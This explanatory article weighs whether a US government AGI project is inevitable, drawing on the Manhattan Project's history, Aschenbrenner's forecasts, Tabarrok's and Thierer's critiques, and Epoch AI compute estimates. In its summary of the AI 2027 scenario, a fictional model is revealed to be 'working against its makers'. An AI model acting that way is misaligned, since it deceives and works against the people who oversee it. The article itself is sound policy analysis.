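# Is a US Government Manhattan Project for AGI Inevitable? The Arguments and the Forecasts

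## What a government AGI project would be

A Manhattan Project for AGI is a hypothetical programme in which the US government would start and direct a large, urgent effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The name comes from the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop the leading American systems. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that some form of government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028, and later that year a commission that advises Congress recommended funding one. Other writers expect companies to keep control of development, or expect the government to increase its control without ever running its own project. The dispute is partly about what the government will do and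 partly about definitions, since people who call a project inevitable do not all mean the same thing by "project" or "inevitable".

### The original project

The atomic bomb programme began slowly. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that a uranium chain reaction might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible and that German physicists were working on uranium. Roosevelt formed a small committee, but the full commitment came three years later, after the United States had entered the war. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's official history (Gosling, 2010), the Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August 1942 and put Colonel Leslie Groves in charge on 17 September, and Roosevelt approved full-scale production plants on 28 December. The Army kept control until a 1946 law moved the programme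 to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which continued the government's monopoly on atomic research (Fehner and Gosling, 2012).

The Manhattan Project cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. The Congressional Research Service (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, puts spending in the peak year at 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP) and 1% of federal outlays. The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but turnover at the construction sites meant that many more people worked on the project in total. Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, lost a fifth of its builders every month. Using the project's personnel records, the historian Alex Wellerstein estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013) that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by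 August 1945, roughly one American in 250.

Very few of the people on the Manhattan Project were at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons. The laboratory took about 4% of the money, while Hanford and the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, took around 80%. Companies did much of the work of building and running those plants, under Army direction. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Partners* (2014), DuPont agreed to take on plutonium production only after a call from Roosevelt, and then insisted on a one-dollar fee and on leaving every patent to the government. The Kellex Corporation designed the largest uranium plant and Union Carbide operated it. The project's daily work was therefore heavily corporate, but the government chose the goal, paid, set the pace and owned the result.

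The government also kept the Manhattan Project secret, especially from Congress. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who oversaw wartime science, told Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would ruin the secrecy, and the early funding came from money the president could spend at his discretion. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department almost unlimited funding without understanding what it was for. Harry Truman, the vice president, did not know of the project until Roosevelt died. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, written for the Federation of American Scientists, Wellerstein adds that secrecy hid the project's growth to five times Bush's cost estimate of $400 million and did not keep out Soviet spies.

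### What the name means when people apply it to AGI

Wellerstein observes in the same essay that people who call for new Manhattan Projects, whether for cancer, solar power or nutritional supplements, usually mean little more than a big public investment. Writers on AGI mostly mean something more specific, but they do not all mean the same thing.

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, identify three features of such a project. The US government initiates it, it consolidates private AI resources, especially the computing power used to train and run AI systems (compute), and investment in compute reaches a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at their peaks. They leave open how secret the project would be and how much it would rely on companies. Their upper spending benchmark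 is somewhat imprecise, because the 0.8% of GDP they give for the Apollo years covers all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo alone at 0.4%, the same as the Manhattan Project.

*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) argues that a crash programme only makes sense once a problem has enough "surface area", meaning enough well-defined sub-problems for many people to attack at once. In 1932 no budget could have produced a bomb within three years, because nobody yet knew that the work would divide into sub-problems such as isotope separation, metallurgy and explosive lenses. By 1942 researchers knew this, and more money could speed up the work. Levin and Maas call the corresponding stage of AI research a "runway" and a state's dash down it a "sprint", which might compress a decade or more of work into three and a half to eight years. They think a sprint would resemble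 the Manhattan Project in its massive funding and strategic urgency, but it could consist of covert support for private companies at scattered sites rather than a laboratory in the desert.

They assumed that spending on this scale, which they estimated at about $80 billion a year, would be effectively beyond the private sector, but that assumption is now out of date. Five years later, Berg and Ho found that American purchases of AI chips were already on course to exceed that sum without a national project. A huge budget therefore no longer distinguishes a state project from a commercial one, and the definition has to depend more on who directs the work.

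Others use the name for just one or two traits. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* uses it for merging several Western efforts into one, and a critic in Lawfare uses it for secretive, centralised development. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. These differences matter for any prediction. If Washington secretly rushed to subsidise three rival companies, that would be a sprint by Levin and Maas's definition but not a Manhattan Project by Berg and Ho's, because nobody would have pooled the compute.

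### Degrees of government involvement

There are options between leaving AGI to private companies and a state takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, places a single project under direct government control at the extreme end of a spectrum. *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the most exact test available for where on that spectrum a government-led project begins. It counts a project as government-led only if the US government decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and acquires the finished model so that it can deploy its copy as it sees fit. The government need not choose the training data or own the only copy. Buying or seizing a system after a company has built it does not qualify.

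| Degree of involvement | What the government does | Government-led project? |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Sets rules, requires tests, may block a release | No |
| Purchasing | Buys models or services that companies develop on their own account | No |
| Equity stake | Owns shares in a company that still runs its own training | Not by itself |
| Single contractor | Commissions one private laboratory to build the system | Yes, if it holds both powers |
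| Consortium | Coordinates two or more laboratories in one project | Yes, if it holds both powers |
| Takeover (nationalisation) | Moves a project that began in a private laboratory into a government one | Yes, if it holds both powers |
| Government laboratory | Builds the system from start to finish in its own laboratory | Yes, if it holds both powers |

A contract to build AGI for the government would count as a government project, but a government equity stake in an AGI company would not. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the host government buys stock in an AGI company, vets its staff and can halt the development of more advanced models on safety grounds, yet the company remains a private venture. Under a contract, the government might own no shares and still decide when training starts and take delivery of the model.

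The forms in the middle of the table are harder to classify when the government compels companies to take part. Anderson-Samways and Delaney treat compulsion as a separate form, in which the government uses a law such as the Defense Production Act to make one company accept the job. That act lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the president might also use it to claim so much compute that nobody outside the government's project could train a frontier model. This would have much the same effect as a takeover, although every company would keep its owners, but lawyers dispute whether the act allows it. Cheng and Katzke's *Soft Nationalization* (2024) defines nationalisation in the traditional sense as bringing private assets under state ownership, and The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) warns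 that the word can obscure as much as it explains.

Two hypothetical cases from Anderson-Samways and Delaney show how strict their test for a government-led project is. In the first, the White House receives a daily report on a company's training run and may stop it, but never does, and the company then deploys the model itself. This fails the test because the government acquires nothing. In the second, a law requires companies to give the government a copy of any model with important military uses, but this also fails because officials had no say in the training. The two measures together could pass. A government could therefore, in principle, create a government-led project by adding one ordinary-looking power to another, without ever announcing it.

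The test differs from the popular idea of a Manhattan Project. The original would count as a consortium, since the Army coordinated several laboratories. But a quiet contract with one company would also count, though few people would compare that to the original. The accompanying forecasting question concerns only the first system to reach what Anderson-Samways and Delaney call AIR-10, the level at which an AI makes leading research teams ten times faster at algorithmic progress. If a private company reached that level before a vast federal crash programme did, the question would resolve as "no".

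### Base rates, conditional probabilities and medians

A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in comparable past cases. If the government led the development of 4 of 10 past technologies that resemble AGI, the base rate is 40%. The result depends heavily on which ten technologies are in the comparison set, called the reference class. Replacing three of the government-led cases with private ones would lower the base rate to 10%.

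A conditional probability is the probability of one event, assuming that another occurs. Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked people how likely it was that a government-led project had built AIR-10, assuming that AIR-10 first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of AIR-10 first appearing there by then, and a 20% chance that it does so and the government's project built it. Their conditional probability is 20 divided by 50, or 40%. Quoting the 40% without the assumption would double their forecast that both things happen, which is 20%.

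The median forecast is the middle one when all the forecasts are listed in order. If five people say 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 90%, the median is 20%, while the mean is 33% because the 90% forecast pulls it up. Anderson-Samways and Delaney's headline "median probability" is a mean. Each participant gave a personal median, to allow for doubt about their own estimate, and the two researchers averaged those medians.

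### Three meanings of "inevitable"

Someone who calls a government AGI project inevitable may mean that it will happen whatever anyone does. Aschenbrenner's language comes close to this. In a passage that Tabarrok quotes in *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, he writes that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will not look like a San Francisco start-up "whether we like it or not". This is a very strong claim, because the probability of the project has to stay close to 1 even if companies, voters and officials all try to prevent it. Evidence that governments took control of nearly every comparable technology would support the claim, especially if it included cases where powerful interests fought government control and lost. The claim would be much harder to defend if a fair number of comparable technologies had stayed private, or if informed forecasters gave estimates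 far below 100%.

A more modest claim is that a project is the default, meaning that it will probably happen unless people resist it. For example, the probability might be 80% if nobody objects and 30% if enough people do. Barnett and Scher (2025) hold a similar view in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. They have seen no credible account of how light regulation of private companies stays stable, and they expect governments to involve themselves more as AI gains military and economic weight. But they treat a US national project as only one possible outcome and argue for an international halt instead, which would make little sense if they thought a project was inevitable. The relevant evidence is the direction of government policy and how easily it reverses. At least one step towards government control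 has already been reversed. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and his successor's administration revoked it in January 2025.

The atomic bomb project fits the default reading better than the stronger one, because it became inevitable only over time. In October 1939 Roosevelt was at first noncommittal and worried about finding the money. Gosling writes that no single decision created the project, and calls Roosevelt's approval in December 1942 "inevitable" given the many earlier decisions that had gradually committed the country.

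The remaining possibility is that a project becomes certain once AGI is visibly close. In Levin and Maas's account, states keep asking whether any amount of funding would get them to AGI quickly, and the answer is "no" for years before it becomes "yes". This view is compatible with poor overall odds of a project. If the government is 95% likely to act on a clear warning, but there is only a 40% chance of a clear warning in time, the probability of a project that follows a warning is 38%. How officials behave as signs accumulate, and whether they interpret those signs as investors do, would test the view. In 2020 Levin and Maas took the lack of multibillion-dollar annual funding for any AI laboratory as evidence that the point where funding could quickly produce AGI was not yet in sight. Funding has since reached that level, but Bostrom wrote in 2025 that no national government was publicly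 known to operate a frontier AGI effort.

There is also mixed evidence from the 1940s. Britain did important early theoretical work on the bomb but could not spare the resources for a full programme while fighting for survival. Germany had the physicists but never formed a coherent strategy. The United States did build the bomb, but three years passed between Einstein's letter and Groves's appointment. If AI were finished less than three years after it became visibly close, a government that was certain to act could still act too late.

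## The case that a government project will come

The fullest argument that the US government will take charge of AGI is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. OpenAI had fired him two months earlier, he says because he asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, reports that he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays. He therefore stood to gain if investors expected AGI soon, though it is less clear that the fund would profit if the government took over the leading labs.

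In the chapter *The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that people who debate licensing schemes and safety standards misunderstand what kind of technology AGI is. He expects it to be more like nuclear weapons than the internet, and calls it "an insane proposition" that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

He never lists his premises, but the argument runs roughly as follows.

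1. AI models will keep improving predictably as developers use more compute and better algorithms.
2. This will produce AGI within a few years, and AGI will soon automate AI research and lead to superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage.
4. China will compete for it, both by building its own systems and by stealing American ones.
5. Start-ups cannot protect such a technology from a determined state, and nobody should trust them to command it.
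6. Some shock will make all this obvious to officials, who will then act fast and on a huge scale.

The conclusion is that the national security state will take over the direction of AGI development "in one form or another".

Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, as officials began asking whether the country needed an AGI Manhattan Project. He expected some form of project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, would begin in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would exist by 2030.

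He writes that the project need not be literal nationalisation, and that the laboratories might deal with the Department of Defense much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. Boeing can sell its stealth fighters only to the government but sells airliners to anyone. For AGI he imagines a joint venture between cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government, which the laboratories would join more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). He concedes in a footnote that this would involve private companies more than is usual for a weapon of mass destruction, since no company may possess a finished nuclear weapon. Unlike the Manhattan Project of the 1940s, his version would involve Congress, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

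He also makes far more specific predictions, that the leading laboratories will merge, Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers will move to a secure site. Because the forecast contains both broad and specific claims, it is hard to say what would prove him right. Large defence contracts with several rival laboratories might count as "some form of government AGI project" without any merger. By Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test, that arrangement would count as government-led only if officials could start and stop the training and took delivery of the model.

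### Which premises the argument needs

The forecast of continued scaling comes from *From GPT-4 to AGI*, where Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten. The compute used to train leading models had been roughly tripling each year, which is about half an order of magnitude. Better algorithms were reducing the compute needed for a given result at about the same rate. Over four years, each trend gives a gain of about 100 times, and the two together give about 10,000 times. His headline figure is about 100,000 times, which requires another factor of ten. That could come, for example, from the $100 billion cluster of chips that he calls plausible by the end of 2027. He expected this scaling to bring a jump as large as the one from GPT-2, which he compares to a preschooler, to GPT-4, which he compares to a smart high-school student. He also warned that the jump might not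 happen, because developers were running out of internet text to train on and the models would plateau without new methods.

If AI progress had plateaued, Aschenbrenner's dates would have been wrong, although a government project could still have come decades later. Progress continued, and the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that many measures of AI investment, performance and adoption are doubling every few months. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, scored the dated forecasts in 2026 and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Aschenbrenner's good record on computing is only weak evidence that he is right about a government project, because that is a political event.

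He makes a more cautious claim about AGI than about the government, calling it "strikingly plausible" that models will be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027. But a project requires only that officials believe AGI is close. The Army took over the bomb programme three years before a bomb existed, based on what physicists told it. Officials could start an AGI project that fails, or ignore AGI until a company has built it. Short timelines were easier to defend in 2026 than in 2024. Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, think companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, a range that includes his dates but also the mid-2030s.

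The argument depends most on superintelligence being militarily decisive. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner draws a comparison to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He reasons that if billions of automated scientists compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead. Such a lead might even let one side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces before they could be used.

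Without this premise, there is little reason to expect more than large government purchases. Armies depend on electricity too, and Tabarrok points out that nobody ran a Manhattan Project for it. Events so far support a weaker version of the claim. According to *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic introduced in 2026, can rival state-sponsored operations at hacking. Governments have to take such a tool seriously, but owning it does not put an army in the coalition's position. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* adds that other companies, including some in China, already had similar capabilities or soon would. If several developers reach the same capabilities within months of each other, a single government project has less to keep from others.

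Aschenbrenner thought China could compete with the United States both by building its own infrastructure and by stealing American work. He thought it could make adequate chips and build power stations more easily than the United States, since in a decade it had added about as much electricity capacity as the whole American grid has. It lacked the best algorithms but could steal them, and in the security chapter of *Situational Awareness* he estimates that having them would help as much as having a computing cluster ten or more times larger. He most feared the theft of a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a finished model. With the weights of an automated AI researcher, he argued, China could start its own intelligence explosion and erase the American lead at once.

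The case for a government project does not depend entirely on a Chinese rival. Aschenbrenner also argues that no chief executive should personally command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, an argument that would hold even if America had no competitors. Without a rival, though, there is little reason to hurry or to merge the laboratories to pool their chips. Chinese capability did look more threatening by 2026. The Arms Control Association quotes Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, as writing that China may be closer to its own Mythos than many American policymakers hope. The intentions of China's leaders are disputed, however. Aschenbrenner also wrote in June 2024 that the laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but it is hard to tell whether he was right, because a successful theft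 might never become public.

The argument that the Chinese threat will lead to a government project relies on private companies' poor security. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal AGI weights even after a private crash programme, if theft were its top priority. The expert thought only "more or less, a government project" would cut the probability of theft to single digits. In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner writes that security alone is, in some sense, enough to make a government project necessary. The measures he lists include datacentres that have no outside connections and are guarded like military bases, constant monitoring of staff, and the power to threaten leakers with prison.

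Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) support the diagnosis in *AI 2027*, where they judged that no American AI project was on track to be secure by 2027 against theft by states. But the remedy does not follow. The figure comes from one anonymous expert, and the list of measures shows only that companies need the state's help. They could accept guards, clearances and intelligence warnings while still deciding what to train and when. Washington's early steps in 2026 did not test this point. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, described in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), but they cover testing powerful models rather than protecting them.

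Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to change on AI as it had on Covid in the spring of 2020. In early March the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated more than 10% of GDP. Aschenbrenner expected years of neglect of AI, then a clumsy but enormous response once something frightened people. His examples of what might frighten them were AI helping novices to make biological weapons, AI hacking critical systems by itself, and the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI labs.

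Without a shock, officials might still gain control over AI companies slowly, but his dates would be hard to meet. Mythos is close to his hacking example and arrived about when he expected trouble. Axios reports that by early May 2026 White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their plans, and that some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models. The Arms Control Association reads an executive order of 2 June as a sign that defence against AI-enabled cyberattacks had become a national security priority. These events have strengthened the claim that something would make Washington take AI seriously, but not yet the claim about what it would do next. The first-access proposal would not have blocked any release, let alone merged any companies. Covid is also an imperfect precedent for a takeover, since Congress mostly sent money to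 households and businesses and left the businesses in private hands.

If each of the six premises were 85% likely given the ones before it, the probability of all six being true would be about 38%. This calculation is a little unfair to Aschenbrenner, because a project could come without a Chinese rival, or even if companies learned to guard their models. Still, "inevitable" is a stronger word than his evidence allows, and he does not always use it. In his closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*, he describes the whole story as "the single most likely scenario", with very large error bars, and admits that he has almost certainly got important parts wrong. The most likely of many scenarios can easily have a probability below 50%.

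### A partnership with one company

*AI 2027* gives the government a smaller role. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors describe month by month how superintelligence might arrive, based on trend extrapolations and about 25 tabletop exercises. When they published it, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. The leading American developer in the story is a fictional company called OpenBrain.

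In the AI 2027 scenario, the Department of Defense quietly starts buying more help from OpenBrain with cyber operations, data analysis and research in late 2026. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a model that hacks almost as well as the best humans, and someone raises the possibility of nationalising the company. The president's advisers from the tech industry warn that this would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", so the president only adds security requirements to the contract. China steals the model anyway. The White House responds by putting military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and by May the contract requires a security clearance for everyone who works on the models.

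In August, officials draw up a plan to use the Defense Production Act, if America's lead is in danger, to take trailing companies' datacentres and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. *AI 2027* calls this "a huge political and legal nightmare" in a footnote if the other chief executives resist. In October, a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against its makers. Officials get a share in running the company's AI work only after that, through a joint committee with its executives. The officials consider replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but back off when employees protest.

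Aschenbrenner expects a shock to produce a merged national effort. In *AI 2027*, each shock instead increases the government's control over one company, OpenBrain, because officials depend on it to stay ahead of China and fear that a takeover would slow it down. The Chinese government, by contrast, starts nationalising its AI research in mid-2026 in the story. The United States combines its leading projects in only one of the two endings, where OpenBrain goes back to a less capable model.

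Someone could find *AI 2027* entirely convincing and still bet against a government-led project, because Anderson-Samways and Delaney's question would resolve as "no" in that scenario. OpenBrain's AI makes algorithmic progress ten times faster in June 2027, which is the question's AIR-10 level, and the joint committee comes four months later. Before the committee exists, officials get briefings and impose security rules, but OpenBrain decides when to train.

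Something like this partnership also appeals to at least one of the companies. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that in March 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a close partnership between governments and AI developers "super important". The Defense Department had just threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so companies may have to choose between negotiating a partnership and having the government impose one.

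### Predicting a project and recommending one

Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", and one of his headings reads "The Project is inevitable; whether it's good is not". A person could want a government project and still doubt that Congress would pay for it. *The Project* often mixes the two claims, however. Most of the chapter explains why a project is needed, under the heading "Why The Project is the only way". Aschenbrenner argues that it would keep out spies, put superintelligence under a lawful chain of command, and allow one coordinated decision to slow down if the systems looked unsafe. These reasons to want a project support his prediction only if governments tend to do what is necessary, which he himself doubts. He calls Washington "infamously dysfunctional" and recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 for his work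 on the chain reaction.

He sometimes moves from what is needed to what will happen within a few words, as when he writes that the AGI effort "will need to be, will be, integrally a defense project". He also argues from the forecast to a recommendation: "If the government project is inevitable, earlier seems better". This works only if the project is unavoidable. If it is merely likely, starting early could create a project that would otherwise never have existed.

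Aschenbrenner makes a better argument in the chapter when he tells libertarian readers that, even if they dislike the project, officials will see superintelligence as a national security matter and act accordingly. On this reading, he also expects his reasons for wanting a project to persuade Washington. That is a proper forecast, but it needs evidence about how officials behave, and he mostly offers analogies with Covid and the 1940s. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critical essay, calls his narrative "performative", meaning that it makes the dangerous world it describes more likely.

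The *AI 2027* team separated prediction from recommendation more carefully. In a footnote, they deny trying to mix the two to create a self-fulfilling prophecy, and they hope the scenario will not come true. Several of the same people described what they do want in a separate scenario, *AI 2040*, which is nearly the opposite of a secret national project. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race, all AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

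Other writers recommend public ownership without predicting it. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose it only if investors turn away. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the American left to aim to expropriate the AI companies, partly because they are embedding themselves in the security state. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, would put the security state in charge. People with such different aims could end up supporting the same takeover, which makes it somewhat easier to imagine politically. But none of them has shown that Congress or the president would agree.

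### Claims that the project has begun

Some commentators in 2026 wrote as if the project already existed. In *AI is Trump's Manhattan Project*, Malmgren (2026) applies the name to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research. She presents it as part of an effort by President Trump and his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to take control of science away from its established bureaucracy. But the programme concerns what scientists do with AI, and the government could run all of it on models that private companies had trained on their own schedule. In that case, it would not qualify under Anderson-Samways and Delaney's test.

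Pressure on the companies is closer to what Aschenbrenner meant. *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?* describes officials exploring options from regulatory oversight to nationalisation. In Aschenbrenner's timeline, though, officials ask whether they need a project before they start one, and the start could come as late as 2028.

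## The case that private companies will keep the lead

In a July 2024 reply to Aschenbrenner, the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok doubted that the national security state will take over AI research and the main datacentres. He accepts nearly all of Aschenbrenner's other claims. He agrees that spending on AI, the compute it pays for and the efficiency of algorithms will each grow about a hundredfold, that this will produce AGI able to do every cognitive job, and that armies will need it to compete.

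### A civilian industry with a few secret steps

Tabarrok applies the same premises to electricity. It spread quickly, gave great power to whoever had it, and became essential to making every tank and missile. Yet private inventors and companies developed it in many places at once, and private companies still produce most of it. He thinks steel, explosives and computing developed in much the same way, with the government as one of many customers and often not the largest. If Aschenbrenner's premises were enough to bring about a government takeover, several such takeovers should have happened already.

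Tabarrok argues that taking over an industry is expensive and does little to keep a weapon secret. A country with electricity and jet engines still cannot build a B-2 bomber without the right blueprints and engineers. The government can therefore leave the early stages of production open and guard only the last few. He considers nuclear weapons an outlier because governments directly oversee far more of their supply chain than of other weapons' supply chains.

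Tabarrok thinks that whether AGI is more like the bomb or like electricity depends on how much work remains between a trained model and something an army can use. He uses Aschenbrenner's own evidence, which described the models of 2024 as "hobbled" because they lacked the tools and background knowledge to use their full ability. On SWE-Bench, a test built from real programming problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%. With Devin, a product that adds software for working through tasks step by step, the score rose to between 14% and 23%. If so much of the value comes from what surrounds the model, the Pentagon can buy the same model as everyone else and add its own classified context, which it already knows how to protect. Aschenbrenner wants AGI secrets guarded like the blueprints of the B-21 bomber, but Tabarrok notes that much of the supply chain for bombers is private and open.

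One reader of the essay asked which step the United States could stop China from reproducing. The software around the model is a poor candidate, because the start-up where this reader worked had built a good version with a few engineers in a few months. The expensive steps are buying the chips and training the model, and a spy who steals the weights gets the benefit of both. The hard step in building the bomb was enriching uranium, which happened in plants the government controlled, whereas the hard step in AI happens inside commercial companies. Tabarrok would protect a later step, the classified context, but a rival that had stolen the weights could still add context of its own. The weights would need guarding too, although the government could help guard them without taking over the company.

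The point about hobbled models is weaker now than when it was made. Anthropic, a commercial developer, built Mythos without the Pentagon's secret context. This 2026 model can rival state hacking operations, so it is closer to a finished weapon than GPT-4 was.

Tabarrok's premise is also weaker than Aschenbrenner's. Tabarrok grants that AGI will be *essential* to military competition, whereas Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence will be *decisive*. Electricity was essential, but all the great powers acquired it, and none could have disarmed the others by keeping it to itself. If a lead of a year or two in AI could let a country disarm its rivals, electricity would be a poor guide to what governments will do. Tabarrok also chose his own examples, and one of them, the internet, grew out of a network that the Pentagon paid for. His examples show that military importance alone does not make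 a government takeover inevitable, but they cannot show how likely one is.

### Thierer's case against government control

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, Adam Thierer argues mostly about what the government should do. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, published it in June 2026, after reports that senior officials had held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares in the companies or part of their profits. Thierer opposes both outright government ownership and smaller stakes.

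He argues on economic grounds that nobody knows in advance which firms and methods will work. Competition reveals which ones do, and some of today's leading AI companies were unknown to the public a few years ago. If the government owned part of the industry, officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support, and companies would learn to please officials instead of customers. He expects American AI to stagnate as a result and foreign rivals to gain. He also fears for free speech, because a government with a stake in an AI company could influence the answers its products give people.

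These are predictions about what would follow a takeover. Thierer does not predict that companies will stay in charge, and some of his evidence suggests they might not. He reports that the Trump administration acquired equity stakes or special "golden shares" in a dozen companies within about a year, including Intel and U.S. Steel. The administration used its position in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. He also finds support for government control of AI among progressives, populist conservatives, national security hawks and some of the AI companies themselves.

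Thierer's argument supports a forecast only if officials agree about the harm and care enough to hold back. Some do agree. Thierer quotes David Sacks, whom he calls President Trump's AI czar, warning that nationalisation would speed up a fusion of corporations and government. The claim about foreign rivals should matter even to hawks, since a takeover that slowed American companies would defeat its own purpose. But one of Thierer's historical examples suggests that officials can take a long time to accept such arguments. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Congress created in 1938, set airline routes and fares. President Carter brought in the economist Alfred Kahn to fix it, and Kahn concluded that only abolishing it would serve passengers. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, forty years after creating the board.

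### What a national project could buy

Private investors are paying for AI, whereas no company would have paid for an atomic bomb in 1942. The strongest argument that companies will keep the lead is based on how their budgets compare with what a government project might spend.

Berg and Ho calculated in July 2025 how much computing a project could buy if it received the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo. The Manhattan Project's peak share, 0.4%, would be about $122 billion a year, and NASA's share at the height of Apollo, 0.8%, would be about $244 billion. They assume the government spends the larger sum every year for three years, with 80% going to hardware. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 22 billion operations per second for each dollar of its price, and they assume this improves by 30% a year. If all the chips worked on a single training run for 100 days, at 40% of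 their maximum speed and in a number format that doubles their output, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

As a check, Berg and Ho extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American buyers and estimated that pooling all of those chips would allow a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their headline estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 lies between the two results. That estimate is about 500 times the largest training run known when they wrote, and 10,000 times the run that produced GPT-4.

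Electricity did not look like an obstacle. The training run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first.

Without a project, Epoch AI had expected a training run of roughly this size around the end of the decade, so the project would gain about two years. Berg and Ho estimate that merging the country's AI computing under one organisation would give the largest developer four to five times as much compute. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year, so the merger would account for about half of that gain, and it would require no new money.

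They do not predict a project, and they assume that it would have ample political support. They also list things that could go wrong. A war over Taiwan might prompt the project, but it could also cut off the supply of chips. Extra demand might push up prices. Developers also need to do smaller trial runs before a very large one, and money cannot shorten all of that work. The gain is only in compute, and by Aschenbrenner's count better algorithms contribute about as much to progress, so two years' worth of compute should bring AGI forward by less than two years. A new project can also no longer meet the 2027 date, because one that began in December 2026 could not spend three years' money by the end of 2027.

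Private spending has grown far beyond both benchmarks. According to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), five companies planned as much as $828 billion in capital spending for the year: $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft, up to $145 billion at Meta and up to $88 billion at SpaceX, which owns xAI. That total is 6.8 times the Manhattan share, 3.4 times the NASA share and, on the GDP figure that Berg and Ho used, about 2.7% of the American economy.

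Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as warehouses and rockets, and much of the computing power serves ordinary business customers. Even if only half of the money counted, the companies would still be spending 3.4 times the Manhattan share. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, found that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion between July and September, and he thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027. A new federal programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would add about 15% to what the five companies already spend.

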